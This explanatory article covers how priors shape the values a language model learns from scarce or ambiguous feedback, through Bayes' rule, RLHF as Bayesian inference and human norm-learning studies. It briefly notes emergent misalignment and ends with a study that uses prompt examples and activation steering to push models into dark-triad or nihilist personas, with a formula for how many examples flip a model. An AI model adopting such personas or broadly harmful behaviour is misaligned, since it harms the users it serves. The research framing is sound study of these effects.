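# How sample-efficient learning changes the role of priors in acquiring values

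## What does it mean for a model to learn a value from a few examples?

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how an artificial system comes to act on human preferences, norms and values. A large language model learns values largely from examples, such as sample answers, comparisons between two answers, or a few past choices in a prompt. No set of examples covers every situation the model will meet, so it has to generalize to new cases. When the examples are few, how it generalizes must depend mostly on its prior assumptions.

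### Preferences, norms and values

Suppose a user asks an assistant for comments on a poem and receives two replies, one frank and one flattering. The user's choice of the frank reply expresses a preference, which is one person's ranking of the options. If the members of a writing workshop expect every reviewer to name at least one weakness, that expectation is a norm, or shared rule of conduct. A value is a broader disposition that carries over to new cases, so an assistant that values frankness will also be frank about a business plan or a worrying rash.

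Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, draw similar distinctions from social science. Values are abstract priorities that hold across situations, while norms are expectations tied to a context and a role. Morals are judgments of right and wrong, and carry a stronger sense of obligation than most everyday norms. Technical work often blurs these distinctions. Among the 281 alignment papers that Dönmez and Falenska surveyed, the most common label for a paper's target was "underspecified", and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably. The difference matters in practice when a model learns from few examples. A user's choice between two comments on a poem is decent evidence of what that user likes in comments on poems, but weak evidence of a value, because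 a value also applies to cases the user has never judged.

Researchers usually infer a model's values from its output, and the method affects the result. The simplest method is a questionnaire, such as the psychological survey PVQ-40, which describes forty people and asks respondents how much they resemble each one. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared such answers with the actions that people and language models chose in scenarios about careers, investments and other everyday matters. In both groups, the answers corresponded only weakly to the actions.

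Forced-choice tests make a model pick between two values or two actions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, both in abstract pairs and in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had to pick in both settings, its two value rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because weak preferences then dropped out of the ranking. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A forced choice can therefore produce a ranking even when a model hardly has one. According to *GYROval* (2026), earlier studies disagree even about the direction in which the format pushes answers.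 In the tests in *STONIC* (2026), the order of the options changed the choices and the value labels depended on the scorer, so ratings, choices and free text did not form a single profile of a model.

Behaviour in new situations comes closest to the definition of a value, and *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) argues that values show more reliably in choices and trade-offs than in declarations. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable measure based on free-form answers. The study collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. A separate model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The averages of these three probabilities make up the tested model's value on that topic. Two authors checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with the classifications.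 However, a stance on immigration falls short of a disposition. To show that a model has learned a value from particular examples, an experiment needs test cases that differ from those examples.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers train a language model in stages, and the model carries assumptions from each stage into the next. In pretraining, they start with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. They feed it text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network, now called the base model, can continue almost any kind of document in the voice of almost any kind of author. A character that a language model can simulate, with its traits and values, is called a persona. The base model has no settled role as an assistant, but it already assigns higher probability to some answers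 to a moral question than to others.

Many developers add midtraining, further training on documents that comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers used 100 billion tokens for midtraining, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 base models had therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before they were fine-tuned as assistants.

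Post-training covers all training after pretraining that shapes the assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. As in pretraining, the network learns to predict tokens, now those of the answer. For the smaller reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million demonstrations, and other language models wrote most of the answers. They filtered out, among other things, reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that demonstrations of a skill can also teach values that nobody intended to teach.

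Preference training works with comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score responses in line with those rankings. If r is the score, the usual assumption is

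P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for change:

maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed, and β controls how strongly training penalises that change. With a large β, the model stays close to how it behaved before training on the comparisons. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

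A preference comparison records which answer won but not why. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values with other signals and cannot model shared norms. Some preference data contain no human judgment of the answers. For the 200,000 pairs used to train the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a large model and each rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.

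The reward in reinforcement learning can also come from other sources. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A program can check answers in mathematics or code but not answers to open-ended requests, so the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on an openly available reward model, and Ettinger and colleagues used another language model as a judge. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers therefore partly decide how closely a model keeps to its earlier behaviour during this stage.

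### Learning from the prompt

A model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might paste in three old emails and ask for a fourth in the same style. The effect ends with the conversation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles for such examples. They may bring out an ability the model already has, as when a few translated sentences show that the user wants a translation, or they may give the model new information, such as one person's tastes. In-context steerability is the model's ability to let information in the prompt override its prior. The paper measures this by showing a model several outputs from one person or source and recording how much probability it gives to the next one.

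A prior is what a learner treats as likely before it sees a particular set of examples, so it depends on which examples are meant. When the examples are in a prompt, the prior includes all the effects of pretraining and post-training. When they are the first demonstrations in fine-tuning, it is whatever the base model already tended to do. Researchers infer a network's prior from its behaviour before the examples, because the network contains no explicit list of hypotheses and their probabilities.

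### Why examples alone are not enough

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, first stated that a learner with no bias cannot generalise. Everything else here depends on this point. Suppose an assistant drafts comments on other people's work and has to learn when its user wants them frank and when gentle. Three facts describe each situation: whether the author is a friend or a colleague, whether the work is a draft or finished, and whether the author asked for comments. That makes eight situations. A rule assigns "frank" or "gentle" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

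The user now gives one example for each of the four situations that involve friends. The reply is frank if the friend asked and gentle if not. These four examples rule out 240 rules and leave 16. Then a colleague asks for comments on a draft. Eight of the remaining rules call for a frank reply and eight for a gentle one, and the split is the same for every other situation with a colleague. A learner that allows all the rules and relies only on the examples can do no better than chance with colleagues. Even a thousand more examples about friends would not help, because the remaining rules already agree on how to reply to friends.

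The rules "be frank when asked" and "be frank when a friend asks" both fit all four examples, so the model needs some other basis for choosing between them. Mitchell called this a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it, and the current term is inductive bias. A preference for short rules would select the first rule, while an expectation that people are cautious at work would select the second. A prior is one way to describe an inductive bias, which also depends on the design of the network and the training procedure.

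The same bias determines how broadly a model generalizes from its examples. Some models trained on a narrow set of bad examples go on to behave harmfully in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The four verdicts about friends are ambiguous feedback because they fit several values equally well. More verdicts about friends would not help, but a single verdict about a colleague would. Feedback is scarce when there are too few examples to outweigh the prior. If the assistant starts out nearly certain that its user wants gentle comments everywhere, it may attribute two frank verdicts to carelessness. In that case, more frank verdicts would help.

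Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. An assistant whose prior already favors the rule "be frank when asked" will learn that rule almost at once, but it may be slow to learn that the user makes an exception for colleagues. Another assistant might learn quickly because each example gives it stronger evidence, meaning that the example shifts its odds between two hypotheses by a larger factor (the likelihood ratio). The two assistants could look equally efficient on a test where the rule favored by the first assistant's prior is correct.

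### How much data each source supplies

Published figures come mainly from open models because the companies behind the leading closed ones do not disclose their training data, as Liu, Ranjan and colleagues observe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). They pretrained their own fully released model on 7.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI reports 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For preference training, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested curated sets of 170,000 to 190,000 pairs, close to the number used for Olmo 3.

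| Source of examples | Typical quantity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in one prompt | 2 to 55 | Sorensen and colleagues |
| Choices or answers from one person | 3 chatbot comparisons, 9 flight choices or 21 survey answers | Sorensen and colleagues |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | about 105,000 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Preference pairs in post-training | 170,000 to 200,000 | *When Data is the Algorithm*; Ettinger and colleagues |
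| Demonstrations | about 2.3 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Midtraining | about 100 billion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Pretraining | 5.9 to 33 trillion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; *DeepSeek-V4* |

The figures for prompts reflect a test that allowed only 1,024 tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 models accept a million tokens at once, though even that is one part in 33 million of the larger model's pretraining data. Post-training data is also small compared with pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, against 5.93 trillion in pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 130. But token counts are a poor guide to influence, because developers pick post-training data to push behaviour in a chosen direction, while most pretraining text has little bearing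 on any particular value.

How much do a language model's prior assumptions, especially those from pretraining, determine which values it learns when feedback is scarce or ambiguous? Do learners that need fewer examples rely more on those assumptions, or does that depend on what makes them efficient?

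## Why would fewer examples mean more reliance on the prior?

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a learner should combine its prior with evidence. It follows arithmetically from the rule that the prior decides more of the outcome when a learner receives fewer examples. Receiving few examples is different from needing few, however. A learner that needs few examples may rely on its prior more or less than other learners do, depending on what makes it efficient.

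### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the reviewing assistant now works for a writing workshop and has to find out which norm the members follow. One candidate, H, is "name the worst flaw first". The rival hypothesis, R, is that the workshop follows some other norm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after an example x is

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x).

Here P(H) is the prior, and P(x | H) is the probability of such an example if H is true. The same equation holds for R. Dividing the equation for H by the one for R removes P(x) and leaves

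P(H | x) / P(R | x) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(x | H) / P(x | R)].

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If the examples are independent of each other given the norm, each one multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the examples' log likelihood ratios.

The prior appears only once in this sum, however many examples follow, so it can easily outweigh two examples but hardly matters after two hundred informative ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for examples in a prompt, except that in its fitted version the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

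Suppose the assistant starts by giving H a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Each example is a comment that the members praised, and is twice as probable under H as under R, so it doubles the odds. After six examples the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. The seventh raises them to 128 to 99, or 56%, so it takes seven examples for H to become more probable than R.

### Two ways to need fewer examples

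Stronger evidence would reduce the number of examples needed. If each example were four times as probable under H, four examples would be enough, because 4⁴ = 256. A higher prior on H would have the same effect. An assistant that gave H 10% from the start, or odds of 1 to 9, would also need four examples if each were twice as probable under H, because 2⁴ = 16.

The two routes differ on other norms because probabilities have to add up to 100%. If there are 100 possible norms, an even prior gives 1% to each. A prior that gives 10% to each of nine common norms has only 10% left for the other 91, or about 0.1% each. The workshop might follow one of these 91 norms, such as "comment only by asking questions".

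| Assistant | Prior for the common norm | Examples needed | Prior for the unusual norm | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even prior, ratio 2 | 1% | 7 | 1% | 7 |
| Even prior, ratio 4 | 1% | 4 | 1% | 4 |
| Prior favours common norms, ratio 2 | 10% | 4 | 0.1% | 10 |

Stronger evidence makes both the common and the uncommon norm easier to learn. A prior that favours common norms makes the common one easier to learn, but the uncommon one harder than it was under an even prior. Such a prior can still be worth using. If nine workshops in ten follow common norms, the assistant needs 4.6 examples on average instead of seven. But it needs ten to learn the tenth workshop's norm, and the members of that workshop may never supply that many.

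An assistant cannot get stronger evidence just by giving each example more weight. If the true likelihood ratio is 2 and it assumes 4, a few flukes will convince it of the wrong norm. A higher ratio has to come from more informative examples or a better understanding of how they came about. For human verdicts, a ratio of 4 is realistic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and annotators err independently. Then 68% agreement means each annotator is right 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the likelihood ratio of one verdict is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But some of the disagreement probably reflects different values rather than mistakes, in which case a verdict is good evidence of what one annotator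 wants but weaker evidence of what people in general want.

The likelihood ratio therefore also depends on assumptions about how people produce examples, which are separate from the prior over norms (how likely each norm is before the learner sees any examples). A learner with a good model of its teachers can rely less on that prior, but it still relies on the model as well as the examples.

### Examples that cannot decide

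In the cases so far, feedback was scarce, and more of it would have settled the matter. More feedback doesn't help when it is ambiguous, because ambiguous feedback has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so each example adds nothing to the sum. If the assistant gave a norm a probability of 1% before seeing such examples, it should still give it 1% after seeing a thousand.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a traveller who books an expensive flight with the airline JetBlue. The traveller may like JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. If all the traveller's later choices are between expensive JetBlue flights and cheap flights with other airlines, those choices will never distinguish between these explanations. A cheap JetBlue flight among the options would help, and so would the traveller's own words. Someone who asks for "the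 JetBlue flight" has shown that the airline matters, though perhaps price does as well.

Lin and colleagues built a flight-booking model on this idea. It assumes that people choose words partly to pick out a flight and partly to reveal what they like, and it updates its estimate of their preferences by Bayes' rule. Because it got more evidence out of the same requests, it was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as descriptions of an action.

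Their booking game also shows how many tastes can fit the same choices. Each traveller had a hidden taste consisting of eight weights, for features such as airline and price. Each weight could take five values, so there were 5⁸ = 390,625 possible tastes. A game lasted six rounds with three flights in each, so there were only 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of choices. On average, more than 500 tastes share each sequence. Some of these differ only in how strong the preferences are and would always lead to the same bookings, but many would lead to different bookings later. A model that saw only the choices would have to rank those tastes by its prior.

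In practice, scarce and ambiguous feedback differ only by degree. If each example favours a norm by a likelihood ratio of 1.05, a norm that starts at 1% needs 95 examples to become more likely than not. A developer with a large dataset could treat such feedback as scarce and collect more, but for a user who makes only a handful of choices, it is in effect ambiguous.

### A taste that comes in degrees

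Many preferences are not a matter of yes or no. An assistant may need to estimate how frank a user wants its comments to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the user's ratings vary from day to day. If both the tastes in the population and the noise in the ratings follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (user's average) + (1 − w) × (population average), with w = n / (n + k).

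Here n is the number of ratings, and k is σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of tastes in the population. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the population average. Each source is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The average of n ratings has a precision of n/σ² and the population has a precision of 1/τ², so the data's share of the total is n / (n + σ²/τ²).

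Suppose the population average is 4, this user's ratings average 7, and k is 10. After five ratings, the data has a weight of 1/3, so the assistant's estimate is 5. After 30 ratings, the weight is 3/4 and the estimate is 6.25. A user who wants a 7 will therefore get overly gentle comments for quite a while.

The two sources of efficiency change k in opposite directions. Clearer ratings lower the noise variance, which lowers k. Better knowledge of the population, such as knowing that this user is an engineer and that engineers differ less in their tastes, lowers the population variance, which raises k. The table shows both changes after five ratings. Its last column gives the average distance between the estimate and the true taste of an unusual user, whose taste lies three points from the group's average.

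| Case | Noise variance | Population variance | k | Weight of the data | Average squared error in the group | Shortfall for the unusual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Clearer ratings | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Narrower group | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 2.4 |

The assistant that knows about the narrower group has the lowest average error but gives the unusual user the worst result. An evaluation that reported only the average would rank this assistant first.

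### How people learn rules from a few cases

People also learn norms from few examples, and some psychologists explain this with the same arithmetic. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a child who sees a few adults make moral decisions and must later judge new people and situations. In the paper's model, a moral theory is a set of weights on principles for how much other people's welfare counts, such as that of relatives compared with strangers. The child infers these weights from the adults' decisions rather than simply copying them. The inference is hierarchical, so the child learns general expectations along with each particular conclusion, and those expectations guide later conclusions. A few unclear observations from different settings can then support each other, much as other users' tastes support the estimate for one user.

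Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also distinguish between inferring a value and adopting it. A child, for example, can work out what a neighbour values without coming to share it. In their account, learners adopt the values of people they care about, then adjust those values to fit their own feelings about particular individuals.

Examples of a rule rarely show what the rule excludes, but a learner can still infer its limits using the size principle. If the examples are drawn at random from the cases the true rule covers, a rule that covers fewer cases gives each one a higher probability. Suppose a narrow rule covers 10 cases, and a broad rule covers the same 10 and 90 others. Each of the 10 has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. One example from those 10 therefore favours the narrow rule by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1.

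*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that the size principle helps to explain fine distinctions in everyday morality, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes the experiments. When participants saw violations in which someone caused an outcome, they applied the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They extended the rule to omissions only when the examples included omissions. This fits the size principle, because a rule against both acts and omissions covers more cases, and if that were the rule, a series of examples with only acts would be a coincidence.

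The prior seems to matter here as well, since participants inferred a rule about acts from a single violation. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest that people learn the bias toward such rules rather than being born with it. Most of the rules people have met concern acts, so they expect the next one to as well. On this view, the prior for a new rule comes from earlier examples, as a language model's prior comes largely from pretraining.

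Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the size principle quantitatively in *Rational learners and parochial norms*. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, most often from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore the same item of clothing, such as a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each one a violation of a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

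The researchers varied the share of the island's population in the group with the violations. If the group made up 20%, a rule for that group alone predicts each violation five times as strongly as a rule for everyone, so four violations favour the narrow rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. If the group made up 80%, four violations favour the narrow rule by only 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 to 1.

| Size of the group with violations | Odds from the four examples for the narrow rule | Adults who extended the rule to the other group | Prediction for a Bayesian learner with an even prior |
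|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% | 29% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 70% | 50% |

The adults' answers moved in the direction that the size principle predicts, but in every condition the adults extended the rule more often than the Bayesian learner. Partington and colleagues infer that people have a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. That can only be part of the explanation, because no single prior fits all the results. If the percentages stand for probabilities, the 28% in the top row would require prior odds of about 240 to 1 for the inclusive rule, and the 48% for the 80% group only about 2 to 1. The adults must also have given the four examples less weight than the Bayesian learner does, perhaps because some adults did not see the video as a random draw from all the offenders on the island.

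The same study tested 120 children. When the violations came from the 20% group, 5- and 6-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for 7- and 8-year-olds. The younger children's judgments of who was breaking the rule hardly depended on the size of the group. They saw the same four examples as the older children but drew less evidence from them, so their answers mostly reflected what they expected of rules in general.

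Learners also need a default for cases that no rule mentions. In the *Unspoken Rules* (2018) experiments, people who learned only prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, and people who learned only permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that other actions were allowed, though less so for actions that might cause harm. The default therefore depended partly on a prior and partly on what people inferred about the teacher's intentions from the choice of examples.

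The discussion so far concerns which rule a group follows, but that rule may be a bad one. *Learning social rules* objects that moral rules, unlike arbitrary ones, should also serve a purpose. If a law lets men vote but not women, a good statistical learner will quickly learn the exclusion. But it has to reflect on what voting is for to see that the exclusion is unjustified, because more examples of the law would never show this.

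### The starting model as a prior in preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to a formula much like Bayes' rule. As described earlier, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For a given prompt, let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, P(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

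Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P₀(y)].

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term with a multiplier λ that enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log [P(y) / P₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log P(y) gives log P₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best possible model is therefore

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

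where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some authors use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, and the exponent then becomes β × reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The prior is the starting model, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the factor exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the evidence. The paper shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence between the trained model and P*, which is a common way to approximate a Bayesian posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

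The parallel is easiest to see with two answers, A and B:

log [P*(A) / P*(B)] = log [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

Suppose the starting model answers frankly 1% of the time and gently the rest. The frank answer's reward is two points higher, which means annotators prefer it about 88% of the time. Training to the optimum raises its probability to only about 7% with β = 1, but to about 97% with β = 0.25. If both answers have the same reward, training leaves their odds unchanged, as with ambiguous examples. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

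The analogy is incomplete because the evidence in Bayes' rule grows with every example, while the number of comparisons does not appear in the penalised optimum. More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but only lowering β, which developers choose, weakens the pull of the starting model. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the same reward ten times. A developer who chooses a small β can therefore push a model far from its prior with few comparisons, and one who chooses a large β can leave it almost unchanged despite many.

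Actual training may also stop far from the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, omit the penalty. The formula then no longer applies, and Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. The starting model still matters during training, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model produces. For example, training can rarely reinforce frank answers if the model almost never gives them.

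### Do networks follow Bayes' rule?

One objection to this arithmetic is that neural networks do not carry out Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained networks can come close to Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but argues that this does not make training a Bayesian update over the network's weights. *Position* (2026) adds that even networks designed to be Bayesian rely on approximations that can break Bayes' rule.

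Learning from examples in a prompt is easier to test. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gave models a series of coin flips, such as 50, and had them make up more flips before predicting another. Their predictions should stay the same on average, because invented flips contain no new information. Models such as Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 mostly met this requirement when they invented 25 flips, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when they invented 100. With numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, most of the models failed clearly even on short runs. The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

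The direction of the models' errors matters more for the role of priors. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this in base models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave a model a short text such as "I prefer reading social observers" and recorded how far it shifted the odds between two continuations, such as Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. They then compared this with the shift Bayes' rule requires, given the model's own probabilities. Across 6,460 cases, the shifts were mostly in the right direction but too small. In the ten models with detailed results, the actual shift rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit that Bayes' rule required. Larger models came closer to the rule. The correlation between required and actual shifts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91).

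If a model discounted every example in this way, the norm with a prior of 1% and a ratio of 2 would need between 14 and 23 examples instead of seven. The model would rely on its prior more than Bayes' rule allows and would be less sample-efficient. This is only an illustration, because Imran and colleagues tested single pieces of evidence about topics like novelists, not values. They suspect the shortfall is partly due to the evidence texts being much less probable than the answers.

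Newer models can update on evidence much more accurately when they reason before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. Without reasoning, the models updated inaccurately and ended up at least 30% less successful than an ideal Bayesian agent at identifying the right protein. With reasoning, recent open models computed almost exactly the right probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

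These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule to a problem stated in the prompt, but not that its values form this way. In the protein task, the prior was written out and the model only had to calculate, whereas a prior about which norms people follow is only implicit in the network's weights. A model might calculate perfectly with the priors in a prompt and still start from a poor prior about its user.

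The exact counts in the examples above therefore do not carry over to real networks, and researchers have to measure how many examples a particular model needs. Networks can also depart from Bayes' rule in the opposite direction from the base models that Imran and colleagues tested. Bayes' rule uses each example once, but developers can fine-tune a model on the same ten examples repeatedly until it reproduces them, however improbable they were at the start.

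The argument about ambiguity does not depend on Bayes' rule, because Mitchell's point about bias holds for any learner. Repeated training on the same ten examples does not remove the ambiguity, because it can make the model fit them perfectly and still leave open how it will behave elsewhere. The formula for penalised training also holds however the network computes, because it describes the optimum of the training objective.

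A network's behaviour before it sees the examples may not fully reveal its prior. Two networks can give the same answers before training, learn the same ten examples and then differ on new cases, because their weights encode those answers in different ways. Measuring a network's behaviour in advance can show how much its answers must change to fit the examples, but it may not show which other answers will change as a result.

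## How many examples in the prompt does it take to change the values a model expresses?

Prompts are useful for studying how evidence overcomes a prior, because the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers can ask the same model the same question after zero, one and a hundred examples, and record how the answer changes. The number of examples needed to reverse an answer depends partly on how improbable the new answer was at the start and partly on how much evidence each example adds. Post-training can affect both.

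### Examples as clues to a concept

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. A biography usually stays a biography, so a network predicts its next words better if it infers what kind of document it is processing. They call this hidden property a latent concept. The examples in a prompt also share a hidden property, such as a task or a speaker, and the network can infer it in the same way:

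P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts from pretraining. Pretraining supplies the concepts and their prior probabilities, and the examples only change how much weight each concept gets. If this is right, a few examples do not teach a model a new value. They select one that it can already represent.

Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the pretraining data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states. They also reproduced the effect in networks trained on a small artificial dataset. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out that the proof relies on assumptions, such as that the concepts are distinguishable, and does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) extended the account to networks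 trained on mixtures of tasks. The networks' behaviour matched a weighted average of several Bayesian strategies, and a trade-off between a strategy's accuracy and its complexity explained which ones they learned.

The main challenge comes from Falck and colleagues, who ran consistency tests that many language models failed. They also measured how fast a model's uncertainty about a coin's bias shrinks as it receives more flips. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, so these models learned less from additional examples than a Bayesian learner would. GPT-3.5 was also too certain when it had only a few flips.

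Other coin experiments found different sources of error. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a biased prior and then update broadly as they should, so most of the error comes from the prior. The flips also influenced the models more than an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received up to 100 flips one at a time. Smaller models often kept their estimates too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 100% when the correct estimate was far from either.

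These results rule out exact Bayesian inference as a general description of in-context learning, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that examples shift a model's log-odds in a regular way and at a measurable rate.

### A formula for the switch

Bigelow and colleagues tested this weaker claim with five personas that the models rarely express by default but can imitate accurately. Three were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two were moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona would answer yes to half and no to the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

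Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions with the persona's answers, formatted as earlier chat turns, followed by a new question. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the answer that fits the persona, averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Post-training had already shaped the priors of all three models.

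The experiment also varied activation steering, which changes the network's internal activity directly. The researchers took the average activity for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that do not. They added a multiple m of this difference to one layer of the network while it processed the prompt.

One equation describes both influences:

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

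Here b is the prior, the log-odds with no examples and no steering. N is the number of examples, and γ measures the strength of their evidence. The exponent contains α, which determines how quickly further examples add less. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, as independent examples do under Bayes' rule. The last term is the effect of steering. The steering strength, m, is negative when steering pushes away from the persona, and a is the shift in log-odds per unit of m.

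The exponent reflects earlier findings that the gain from further examples declines as a power law. If the nth example adds A/n^α to the log-odds, N examples add roughly the integral, A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), so the constant γ is A/(1−α).

The model switches to the persona when the two answers are equally likely, which means log-odds of zero. Setting the equation to zero gives

γN^(1−α) = −(b + a·m),

and so the crossover number of examples is

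N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This applies when b + a·m is negative. Otherwise the model favours the persona before it gets any examples.

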